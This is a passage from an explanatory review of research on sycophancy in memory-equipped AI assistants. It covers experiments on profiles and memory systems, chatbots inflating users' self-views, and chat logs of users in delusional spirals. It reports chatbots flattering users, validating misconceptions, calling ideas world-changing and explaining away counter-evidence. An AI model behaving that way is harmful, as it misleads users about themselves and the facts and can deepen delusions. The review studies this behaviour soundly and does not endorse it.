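Jain and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary use. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had a model read each student's conversation in chunks and build a profile. They did not use a commercial memory feature because companies don't make those available for this kind of testing.

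Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without this material. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite the posts so that any student could plausibly have sent them. Each post ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?"

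GPT-4o judged the answers. It counted an answer as sycophantic only if nothing in it suggested, even gently, that the user had done anything wrong. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5 per cent of a sample of 300 answers. The table shows how often each model's answers were sycophantic with no added material, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model received the student's conversation or profile.

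| Model | No added material | With the conversation | With the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared the user of blame in about three answers out of ten without a profile and in more than seven with one. Llama's results are the least reliable because it produced gibberish with many of the longer texts, and the researchers had to discard 38 per cent of the students' conversations when testing it.

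Surprisingly, a short profile had more effect than the whole conversation it came from. This may be because the profile described the person in a more concentrated form. But the profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Their experiment can't show whether this is right, because no model received the profile without the instruction.

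Two other results suggest that some of the increase in agreement came from a general readiness to side with whoever is asking, rather than a response to each student's particular self-image. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, students' ratings of how well the model understood their personality made no significant difference to how much it agreed with them. For some models, adding unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also increased agreement, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

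Political explanations followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies with and without a student's conversation, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Having the conversation alone made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. For each step up in the accuracy of that inference, the match rating rose on a four-point scale by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT.

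Self-views might follow either pattern. An assistant can tell Ruth she was in the right without knowing anything about her, but it has to know what Colin thinks of himself before it can tell him that an Italian course sounds like another thing he won't finish.

### Tests with invented users

Real conversations are messy, so researchers who want to control exactly what a memory contains have to invent users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each for a particular invented person, and compared models' answers with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models 4 to 16 stored memories, then asked a question that called for a neutral answer.

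In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) describe a test called MIST. They simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception about science, medicine or morality, fed these to three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep), and then had models answer a related multiple-choice question. Xiang and colleagues, in their first experiment, simply put a user's mistaken memory, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before a factual question.

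| Test | Models | What counts as a failure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 14 | Agreeing with a claim that needs correcting | 0.2% to 47.9%, depending on the model | 7.0 points higher on average |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 18 | Letting a stored belief sway a neutral answer | About 30% (mean of 5 models) | 97.8% (median, at least one failure in three tries) |
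| Bensal and colleagues | 5 | Switching from the right answer to the user's wrong one | 5.7% (GPT-5.2 on moral questions, given the whole conversation) | 18.1% to 41.2%, depending on the memory system |
| Xiang and colleagues | 3 | Giving the wrong answer that the memory suggests | 24.3% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 52.3% |

Memory increased sycophancy in all four tests, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how the researchers chose their cases. To find hard cases, Pulipaka and colleagues had a model generate many combinations of memories and questions, kept those that reliably made three other models fail, and then tested them on held-out models. They also counted a case as failed if any one of three answers failed. By that rule the best model, GPT-5.2, fails 59 per cent of the time. For single answers, it fails 36 per cent of the time, and the median failure rate across models is about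 87 per cent. Even these single-answer figures are for difficult cases, which an ordinary user may seldom meet.

In a more informative control experiment, the researchers replaced the memories with ones from other cases and kept the questions the same. Failure rates in the models they tested fell from 59–100 per cent to 6–42 per cent, so the content of the memories was responsible for most of the failures.

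Some of these cases, which Pulipaka and colleagues call identity validation, come close to self-image because the question prompts the model to affirm something the user believes about who they are. Models failed 94.9 per cent of these cases on average, compared with 92.4 per cent where the memory held some other explicit belief and 92.0 per cent where the user claimed expertise. The researchers single out identity as the worst category, but the differences are small, and the judging model's verdict on whether an answer had failed differed from a human's in 11 of 50 cases. It is safer to conclude that models deferred to stored self-views about as readily as to other stored beliefs.

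In a separate set of tests, an irrelevant memory distorted the median model's answer in 53 per cent of cases, again counting the worst of three tries. The highest rate, 61 per cent, was for memories about education affecting answers about health. If a note about Colin's bookcase can shape advice about his physiotherapy exercises, a belief that began with household projects could spread to other parts of his life.

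Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether a profile has to match the user to increase agreement. A matching profile placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so merely having a profile doesn't seem to make models agree more.

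But the researchers had written each message to suit a particular person, so the matching profile was usually also the more relevant one. Ruth's profile wouldn't help a model answer a question about Colin's projects, whether or not the model was inclined to please him. The comparison can't separate deference to the user from the effect of relevant background, which might make the user's claim look more plausible.

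The effect was smaller when other text came between the profile and the message. With about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of conversation in between, agreement was only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with no added material. A long run of maths, science and coding questions alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points, whereas Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations raised it. The two studies used different filler and mostly different models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

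How the user asked mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent from users who seemed open to it. By this measure, Ruth's tone when she asks about her story could affect the answer more than anything the assistant has stored about her.

### Which step is at fault?

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction. When GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier conversation, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 5.7 per cent of the moral questions it could otherwise get right. With only Mem0's notes, it did so on 41.2 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding rates were 1.6 and 40.2 per cent. The notes often included the user's misconception but left out what the assistant had said against it.

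The researchers checked this by varying how the simulated assistant had behaved. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7 per cent) or argued against it (42.1 per cent) made almost no difference to later answers. With Zep, which retains more of the assistant's side, arguing against the misconception lowered the rate from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. Having the user admit the mistake helped most, lowering Mem0's rate to 6.9 per cent.

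Colin conceded nothing and dismissed the nine projects he had finished as the easy ones, so a system like Mem0 would probably store his judgment but not the number of finished projects. People who are surest of their self-views are the least likely to retract them in conversation, so those views may enter memory with the fewest corrections.

How the software presents the notes also matters. On the moral questions, Bensal and colleagues measured a sycophancy rate of 31.2 per cent when models received extracted notes with the usual wording for memories. The rate fell to 21.4 per cent when the raw conversation replaced the notes under the same wording, and to 20.0 per cent when the notes were kept but presented as earlier conversation. The memory wording therefore raised the rate about as much as the extraction did. On the science questions, where all the rates were below 4 per cent, extraction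 had the larger effect.

Xiang and colleagues say the problem arises in the last step, when the model uses the information it has been given. Their first experiment involved no extraction or retrieval, yet answers still shifted towards the mistaken memory. They argue that older memory tests missed this because they mostly measured whether software could find the right note. In four such tests, a model had the right note and still answered wrongly in only 6 to 14 per cent of cases.

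A full record did not protect every model either. In the factual part of Xiang and colleagues' main test, giving the small model Qwen3-8B the whole earlier dialogue raised its sycophancy from 27.4 to 44.7 per cent and cut its accuracy from 49.1 to 30.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 did much better with whole conversations in MIST. Stronger models may be able to weigh a user's mistake against the rest of a conversation, but they can't if the notes omit the rest.

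In MIST, the effect also depended on the subject. GPT-5.2's sycophancy on science questions never exceeded 4 per cent with any of the three memory systems. This is likely because a model learns enough chemistry in training to correct a user's mistake, while its training leaves more room for doubt about a moral dilemma. All the model's information about Colin comes from him, so it may be even more likely to agree with his belief about himself than with a mistaken moral view, though nobody has tested this.

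The same process can also help the user. When the simulated user had been right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to the correct moral answer 87 per cent of the time. Someone with an accurate view of themselves could therefore get better advice from an assistant that remembers it. The danger is that the assistant may give the same weight to a mistaken self-view.

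### Harsh self-views in the tests

Jain and colleagues define agreement as mirroring a user's positive self-image. Suppose Colin, who has a low opinion of himself, drops out of a group project and asks whether he was wrong. If the assistant says that he was, and that this is just like him, it confirms that opinion. GPT-4o would mark this answer as not sycophantic because it finds fault with him. A profile full of Colin's complaints about himself could lower the measured rate of sycophancy while making the assistant more likely to confirm those complaints. The measured rate didn't increase for GPT 5.1, but this doesn't show that its answers were any less likely to echo a harsh self-view.

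MIST doesn't cover harsh or flattering self-views, since its questions concern science, medicine and morals. The five tasks in MemSyco-Bench concern facts, preferences and when a memory applies. Pulipaka and colleagues' identity cases could include both harsh and flattering self-views, but the 94.9 per cent failure rate is an average over all the identity cases.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' standard covers Colin because it counts validating a "diminished" self-belief as a failure, and beliefs about oneself are one of the five subjects of their messages. But their average increase of 6.97 points combines all five subjects and both directions, so it could come largely from flattery or from mistakes about facts.

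Researchers could test this directly by giving a model Colin's actual record along with a profile saying that he struggles to finish things, a profile saying that he is good at finishing them, or no profile. They would then ask the model whether he should take the Italian course and count how often its answers treated the profile as true despite the record. Comparing the results for the two profiles would show whether a remembered harsh self-view influences the answers as much as a flattering one.

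## Does a flattering assistant change how people see themselves?

A model can become more agreeable without changing anyone's mind. If an assistant calls Ruth's story exceptional, she may enjoy the compliment without changing her opinion of the story. Tests of memory such as MIST measured what models answered, not what users believed afterward. In other experiments from 2025 and 2026, people rated themselves, or how sure they were of something, after talking to a chatbot.

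### Feeling cleverer after a chat about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. Their conversations were about politics, not about themselves.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, one with a chatbot instructed to question it, and one with GPT-4o without added instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three new topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare) with 1,019 people. For the third, with 1,183 people, the researchers added Claude and Gemini and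 dropped the chatbot without instructions. They also split the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only agreed or disagreed.

The agreeable chatbots made people more inclined to think they were better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. The abstract doesn't give the size of this change. The effects on political attitudes were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that agreeable chatbots made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while disagreeable ones made them 2.28 points less extreme.

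The change in self-ratings is odd because a conversation about gun control contains hardly any evidence about anyone's empathy. People may have taken agreement with their opinions as a compliment to themselves. Those who rated themselves as more intelligent may simply have been repeating what the chatbot had just told them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled one of their own chatbots on the agreeable one, and its instructions were to make people feel intelligent and correct.

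Either way, the higher ratings show that people's views of themselves became more inflated, not more firmly held. The ratings are averages, so they can't show whether Colin would react as Ruth would. If he distrusts praise, as many people with negative self-views seem to once they have had time to think, his rating might not change at all.

According to Iyer, GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views, so the political effects may not apply to a chatbot that nobody has told to agree. In the third experiment, agreeable chatbots made views more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but did little to change opinions. If self-views work like political attitudes, an assistant that quotes Ruth's three best sentences back to her should influence her more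 than one that only calls her brilliant.

Iyer also describes two experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, with 1,604 participants, about conflicts with other people. In one, participants read an AI's response to an invented dilemma, and in the other they talked to an AI about a real conflict of their own. Those who got sycophantic answers rated themselves as more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic answers also mentioned the other person less. The ratings concerned a single conflict, but someone who is told they were right after every argument could come to believe that they are seldom at fault.

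An assistant can also raise people's opinion of themselves by being useful. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes research in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done. If an assistant tidies Ruth's dialogue, she may credit the improvement to her own talent even if the assistant never compliments her.

### Moving towards the machine

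Flattery is usually about something a person has said or done. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined a less obvious influence on how people see themselves, the chatbot's own manner.

Researchers asked 92 Americans to rate themselves from 0 to 100 per cent on 20 traits, 12 positive and 8 negative. Each person then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, 9 on average, and rated themselves again. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half got impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the results.

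To compare a person with the model, they added up the gaps between the two sets of ratings:

distance = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|,

where s is the person's rating of a trait and a is the model's. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. If Colin rates himself at 30 per cent on a trait and the model rates itself at 80, that trait adds 0.5 to the distance. The largest possible total is 20. The same sum works for comparing two people.

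| Average distance | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Person to model, personal topics | 4.188 | 3.832 |
| Person to model, impersonal topics | 4.545 | 4.384 |
| Person to person, personal topics | 5.319 | 5.065 |

After personal conversations, people described themselves as more like GPT-4o and more like one another. The change after impersonal conversations was smaller and could have been due to chance. Shifts tended to be larger after longer conversations, though the correlation was modest (r = .245).

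The shift was small. Averaged over the 20 traits, the gap between person and model shrank from about 21 points to 19 on the 100-point slider. People's second answers differed from their first by about 8 points per trait, up or down, so most of that movement was unrelated to the model. The evidence that people became more alike is also weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues compared all 1,035 pairs among 46 people as if the pairs were independent, although each person appears in 45 of them.

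Only about a dozen of the 1,919 conversational turns mentioned any of the traits, so the chatbot hardly ever told anyone what they were like. Li and colleagues suggest that people infer a partner's traits from the way the partner talks, and then come to see themselves as somewhat more like the partner. Welker and colleagues had earlier found the same convergence between people after a single conversation. It can evidently happen without anyone noticing. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said their view of themselves hadn't changed.

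These results count against the simplest worry about entrenchment, that an assistant fixes people's self-views in place by reflecting them back. GPT-4o had no access to the participants' ratings, and their self-views drifted towards its traits. If Colin rated himself low on a trait where the model rated itself high, a chat about his plans might raise his self-rating even if the trait never came up. A personal agent that adapts its manner to its user could have a different effect, because its traits would then differ less from the user's self-view.

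Mood is another possible explanation. An assistant trained to be pleasant probably rates itself high on good traits and low on bad ones. Someone who felt cheerful after a friendly chat would rate themselves more kindly, which would bring their ratings closer to the model's. Li and colleagues tested only GPT-4o's default personality, so they can't tell whether people became more like the model or just felt better about themselves. Testing a gloomy chatbot as well would help to distinguish the two.

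Participants gave their second ratings almost immediately after the chat, and Li and colleagues describe the shifts as short-term. Longer studies have mostly measured other outcomes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on a study in which people discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations reliably made them feel good at the time but didn't make them more intellectually humble.

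### When an assistant selects the evidence

Flattery is easy to blame on vanity, but Batista and Griffiths show that an agreeable assistant could mislead someone who has no wish to hear good news. They imagine a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. When there are two possibilities, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

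Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be an exceptional writer or a merely competent one. Suppose 80 per cent of an exceptional writer's passages are striking, compared with 40 per cent of a competent writer's. Each striking passage of her own that someone shows her then doubles the odds that she is exceptional, and each ordinary one cuts them to a third.

Ruth is in fact competent. Ten of her passages chosen at random would include about four striking ones and six ordinary ones, and seeing them would leave Ruth about 2 per cent sure that she was exceptional. A sycophantic assistant instead picks passages that fit what she tells it she believes. If she says she may be exceptional, it shows her eight striking passages and two ordinary ones, and she ends up 97 per cent sure. She wrote every passage, and her only mistake is to assume that the assistant chose them at random.

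Batista and Griffiths prove that such conversations leave users no closer to the truth on average. For example, if half of a group of undecided writers told the assistant they were exceptional and half said they were competent, each half would become surer of what it had said, but the group's average belief would stay at even odds.

The same arithmetic makes Ruth's belief hard to change. One more ordinary passage would lower an undecided writer's confidence from 50 per cent to 25, but after the assistant's selection it would lower Ruth's only from 97 to 90.

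Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to test the idea with a guessing game based on one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another example. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

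| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour did about as badly as those using a chatbot that deliberately confirmed their guesses. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because their first guesses were usually wrong. The comparison is imperfect because 16 per cent of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with about 2 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guesses.

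Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Of the people who talked to the chatbot modelled on Rathje and colleagues' agreeable one, 11.8 per cent found the rule. That is more than with ordinary GPT-5.1, though the difference could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot's responses can also be explained without a tendency to please users. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as something to check, or may simply continue the pattern in the conversation.

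The argument applies to beliefs about oneself only if the assistant selects evidence about the person that fits their self-view. This selection can happen before the conversation starts, for example if the assistant's memory contains Colin's abandoned bookcase but none of his nine finished projects. The person also has to mistake the selection for a fair sample. Some people probably do, since participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users of AI companions, and one said that AI could be "a more accurate mirror" than a therapist because the user held less back from it. But a user who holds nothing back also supplies the evidence, and may later mistake their own opinion for the assistant's.

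The assistant also has to provide much of what the person hears about themselves. In the guessing game, every example after the first came from the chatbot, whereas Ruth gets rejection letters and Colin can see his fence from the window. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their task was abstract and had low stakes. They think deep-seated beliefs might be harder to change, although the effect might also be stronger on subjects where developers have trained models to avoid giving offence.

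*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices with advice from an AI model in 30 settings, some moral, some strategic and some with a correct answer. The model flattered them and offered more considerations on the side they already favoured, but its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts surveyed had not predicted this. The effect was weaker with a more sycophantic version of the model. Schwardmann argues that the advice was informative enough to outweigh the flattery.

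That seems right for decisions on which a model has plenty of information. It is less reassuring about people's views of themselves, where the model may have only their own account.

### Users who came to believe they were extraordinary

In February 2026, Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues took the mathematical argument further. According to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, they concluded that a sycophantic chatbot can drive even a perfectly rational person to delusion. Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence, so a person with a delusion about their own importance keeps that view of themselves despite evidence against it.

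*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots said to 19 people in such spirals. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and some users exchanged tens of thousands within months. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and four felt they had supernatural powers. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

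The researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label the messages. It labelled 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages as containing claims of grand significance. One chatbot told a user that an idea they had just proposed was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6 per cent, the chatbot said that other people admired the user or soon would. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots commonly rephrased what the user had said, extended it a little, and then told them that they were unique and that the idea had enormous implications. Chatbots sometimes explained away counter-evidence.

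The 37.5 per cent figure covers messages that inflated the importance of the conversation as well as those that inflated the user, so it isn't a direct measure of flattery about the self. Across all 28 categories, the model's labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time in a sample of 560 messages.

How the researchers found these users matters more, because the sample includes only people for whom something had gone badly wrong. The logs therefore can't show how often this happens to people who use chatbots. Some users answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, which the researchers advertised publicly and through word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and journalists referred others whose stories they had investigated. Moore and colleagues then left out logs that showed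 no sign of delusions.

The logs can't show that the inflation caused the delusions either. There was no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so chatbots may have told those people they were geniuses just as often. Conversations tended to continue longer after claims of grand significance, but people excited by an idea may both prompt such claims and keep typing. The logs came without diagnoses, and often without the user's full history with the chatbot.

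No one measured how these people saw themselves before they started using a chatbot, either, so the chatbot may have strengthened an old self-view or helped create a new one. A man who becomes convinced that he is a great physicist may have suspected it since school, or he may have thought himself ordinary until he started using the chatbot.

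## Can an assistant deepen a negative self-image?

People with depression often think badly of themselves and can be strongly convinced that they are right. If they also seek criticism, an assistant that tends to agree with its users could worsen their self-image. Psychologists have debated since the early 1990s whether people with depression do seek criticism.

### Feedback seeking in depression

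*Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) traces the dispute to 1992, when Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham reported that depressed students wanted friends and dating partners to see them in a rather negative light, and preferred to meet people who had evaluated them unfavourably. In one experiment, students with negative self-views were sad and upset after hearing criticism, but then chose to hear more.

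Hooley and Richters objected that these students had only filled in a questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory. A high score isn't a diagnosis, and someone in severe depression may feel too wretched to want more bad news. Alloy and Lipman objected that depression makes people apathetic and passive, so they might not care for any feedback. The title of their comment also asked whether the students' choices showed "motivated preference or cognitive balance". Roughly, the students might have picked the criticism because it fitted their other beliefs, without wanting anyone to confirm those beliefs.

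Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi replied the same year with two more experiments. In one, depressed students could choose between meeting an evaluator and taking part in an unrelated experiment. They preferred meeting a critical evaluator to the other experiment, but preferred the other experiment to meeting an admiring evaluator. In the second, mildly depressed students received either praise or criticism and could then ask for more feedback. They were more likely to ask about their weaknesses after praise. That is some evidence of a motive, because a compliment shouldn't make criticism more believable. But the researchers had again used only the questionnaire to identify depression, so Hooley and Richters's objection still applied.

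Giesler, Josephs and Swann interviewed three groups of people: 28 with depression, 25 with low self-esteem but no depression, and 20 with high self-esteem. Everyone in the depressed group scored at least 16 out of 63 on the Beck Depression Inventory and met the psychiatric criteria for current major depression. The depressed and low self-esteem groups had similar average scores on a self-esteem questionnaire (18.8 and 20.4 out of 40), so any difference between them should come from depression or something that goes with it.

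Each participant heard that two graduate students were writing personality profiles of them, and that there was only time to read one. To help them choose, all participants saw the same two summaries, one for each profile. One described someone happy, confident and well adjusted, and the other someone unhappy, unconfident and uncomfortable around people.

| Group | Chose the unfavourable profile | Accuracy of favourable summary (1–11) | Accuracy of unfavourable summary (1–11) |
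|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem (20) | 25% | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Low self-esteem (25) | 64% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Depressed (28) | 82% | 5.7 | 7.9 |

The difference between the depressed and low self-esteem groups fell just short of statistical significance. The depressed participants rated their interest in feedback at 6.9 out of 9, about the same as people with high self-esteem (7.1) and more than people with low self-esteem (5.8). They were therefore not indifferent to feedback, contrary to what Alloy and Lipman had supposed.

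They hadn't lost all interest in favourable feedback either. On an 11-point scale, they rated their wish to read the favourable profile at 7.9 and the unfavourable one at 9.9. When they ranked five attributes by how much they wanted feedback on each, they tended to put their better ones ahead of their worse ones. But only 36 per cent put their best attribute first, compared with 58 per cent of people with high self-esteem, even though praise for something they already thought they were good at wouldn't have contradicted their self-views.

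Giesler and colleagues acknowledge that the unfavourable summary in their experiment may simply have been more accurate for the depressed participants, since it described an unhappy person and they were unhappy. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, calls the evidence for self-verification weak and circumstantial, and argues that people with negative self-views seek criticism because they find it credible, not because they want it. The low self-esteem group's choices fit this view well. All 11 who found the unfavourable summary more accurate chose it, and 8 of the 11 who found the favourable one more accurate chose the favourable one. Self-verification theory predicts the same pattern, so we can't tell from these choices which explanation is right.

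The disagreement affects what an assistant could do. If Gregg is right, someone who thinks badly of themselves should be willing to look at solid evidence that they are wrong, provided they can believe it. If they instead want their self-image confirmed, they may avoid that evidence as well as compliments.

The experiment also doesn't show that choosing criticism prolongs depression, because it lasted only one session. The 1992 research is somewhat more relevant. It found that students in low mood who wanted negative feedback from a roommate in the middle of a semester were more likely to be rejected by that roommate at the end of it. But low mood might explain both the wish for negative feedback and the rejection, if it makes people harder to live with.

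### Asking for reassurance again and again

The psychologist James Coyne had proposed a different explanation in 1976. He argued that depressed people want to hear good things about themselves but ask for them so often that they put others off. Psychologists call this excessive reassurance seeking.

A woman might ask a friend whether she is a burden. He says no, but she suspects he is only being kind, so she asks again a few days later. By the tenth time he is short with her, and she takes his irritation as the real answer. Giesler and colleagues cite a 1992 study of students and their roommates by Joiner, Alfano and Metalsky as evidence that excessive demands for reassurance provoke negative reactions. Rejection then gives the person a new reason for their low opinion of themselves, which can prolong or worsen depression.

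Coyne and Swann make opposite claims about what people want, but both could be true of the same person. The woman might ask for reassurance, disbelieve it, and then look for someone who agrees with her negative view of herself. The mildly depressed students who asked about their weaknesses after hearing praise may have been doing something similar.

An assistant changes the cycle because it doesn't get tired of the question. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support for *Engagement-Optimized Care*. One took things to a chatbot that she wouldn't take to friends and family, because people "get fatigued" if you're always complaining. She can't drive the chatbot away, so she avoids the rejection that causes much of the harm in Coyne's account. But a friend's impatience can also end the asking, whereas a chatbot will answer the fortieth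 time as warmly as the first. Vecchione and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), which argues that chatbots may reinforce the reassurance seeking that goes with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, but doesn't measure whether they do.

### Planning around a self-criticism

Colin isn't depressed, but his belief that he never finishes anything is harsh enough to show how an assistant might do harm. It could accept the belief and plan around it, or help him collect evidence for it. It could also praise him without convincing him, so that he keeps asking for reassurance.

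The evidence on all three is much thinner than the evidence on flattery. In the flattery experiments, researchers randomly assigned thousands of people to different chatbots and then asked them to rate themselves. The evidence on harsh self-views comes mainly from a few dozen users' accounts of their own experience, along with some simulated conversations.

The clearest report of an assistant accepting a self-criticism comes from Reddit. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected about 53,000 posts and comments on seven chatbots, written between late 2022 and June 2025. One user with ADHD said the chatbots "never questioned the fundamental premise that I couldn't do something" and just tried to work around it. The researchers paraphrased quotations to protect privacy, so this isn't the user's exact wording. A single comment can't show how often this happens or whether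 newer models do it less.

An assistant might understandably accept a user's negative description of themselves. Someone who asks for a revision timetable for a person who can't concentrate hasn't asked for an opinion on their concentration. Often the assistant should take them at their word. A person with ADHD may well be unable to do a task in the usual way, and a plan that allows for this may be what lets them finish it.

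Colin is different because his belief about himself doesn't match his record. Suppose he asks for an Italian course "for someone who never finishes anything", and the assistant finds him a two-week taster. He finishes it, but he can tell himself that was only because it was so short. Finishing a full course would have been harder to explain away. The assistant has said nothing unkind, and Colin may be very pleased with the suggestion, but he has missed a chance to test his belief.

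Researchers could test whether a model plans less ambitiously for people who criticize themselves by sending it pairs of requests that are identical except that one contains a self-criticism, then comparing the plans. A study that looked only for harsh or flattering remarks would miss such a difference. Researchers would also need to include people whose self-criticism is accurate, since a model that ignored real difficulties would be no improvement.

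### Collecting evidence against oneself

On a bad evening, Colin might ask the assistant to list everything he has given up on in the past year. It finds the five projects he abandoned. The list is accurate and answers his question, but it leaves out the nine he finished.

Such a list can mislead Colin about his failures just as hand-picked passages could mislead Ruth about her talent. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to be a poor finisher, completing 20 per cent of his projects, or a decent one, completing 60 per cent. Using the same rule for revising odds, he would be 97 per cent sure he was a poor finisher if he considered only the five abandoned projects, but only 0.2 per cent sure if he considered all fourteen.

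Colin asked for a one-sided list, so he ought to allow for that. But he may forget to at eleven at night, with five failures in front of him.

Some users describe something close to this. One woman told Vecchione and colleagues that her chatbot enabled her habit of "dissecting every little situation and conversation" when she could have moved on much faster. Another participant said that the chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist later resolved what the chatbot had amplified. Both described rumination, going over the same troubles repeatedly, and neither said the chatbot had helped to prove a particular belief about them. Still, someone who searches every conversation for what they did wrong will usually find something.

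These participants were already using chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and some had been struggling before they started. They can't know how they would have felt without the chatbot. A few stayed in touch with the researchers for months, and eight kept a diary for four weeks, so their accounts are more informative than single interviews would be. Diary sessions with the chatbot lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours.

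In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that users and chatbots can strengthen each other's distorted beliefs. The user states a belief, the chatbot validates it, and both remarks become part of the context for the chatbot's next reply. The researchers simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. More paranoid remarks from the simulated user led to more paranoid replies from the chatbot, which in turn led to more paranoid remarks from the user.

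Self-criticism could build up in the same way. If a model agrees early on that Colin gives up easily, that agreement becomes part of the conversation it continues. But the simulations concerned paranoia, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take one of six attitudes, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. They used a small model that is now well out of date, and no real people took part. The results make the loop more plausible, but they don't measure how often an ordinary conversation would start it.

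### Praise that doesn't convince

Dohnány and colleagues note that assistants tend to be positive. So when Colin says he never finishes anything, the assistant may well reply, as a friend probably would, that he is being too hard on himself.

If Colin doesn't believe a compliment, he may argue. Giesler and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which people with negative self-views, who thought the person they were talking to saw them favourably, tried harder to seem unworthy of that good opinion. Colin might do this by telling the assistant about the bookcase, the half-painted hall and the guitar. An assistant with memory can save each of these, so a compliment could end up adding failures to his user profile.

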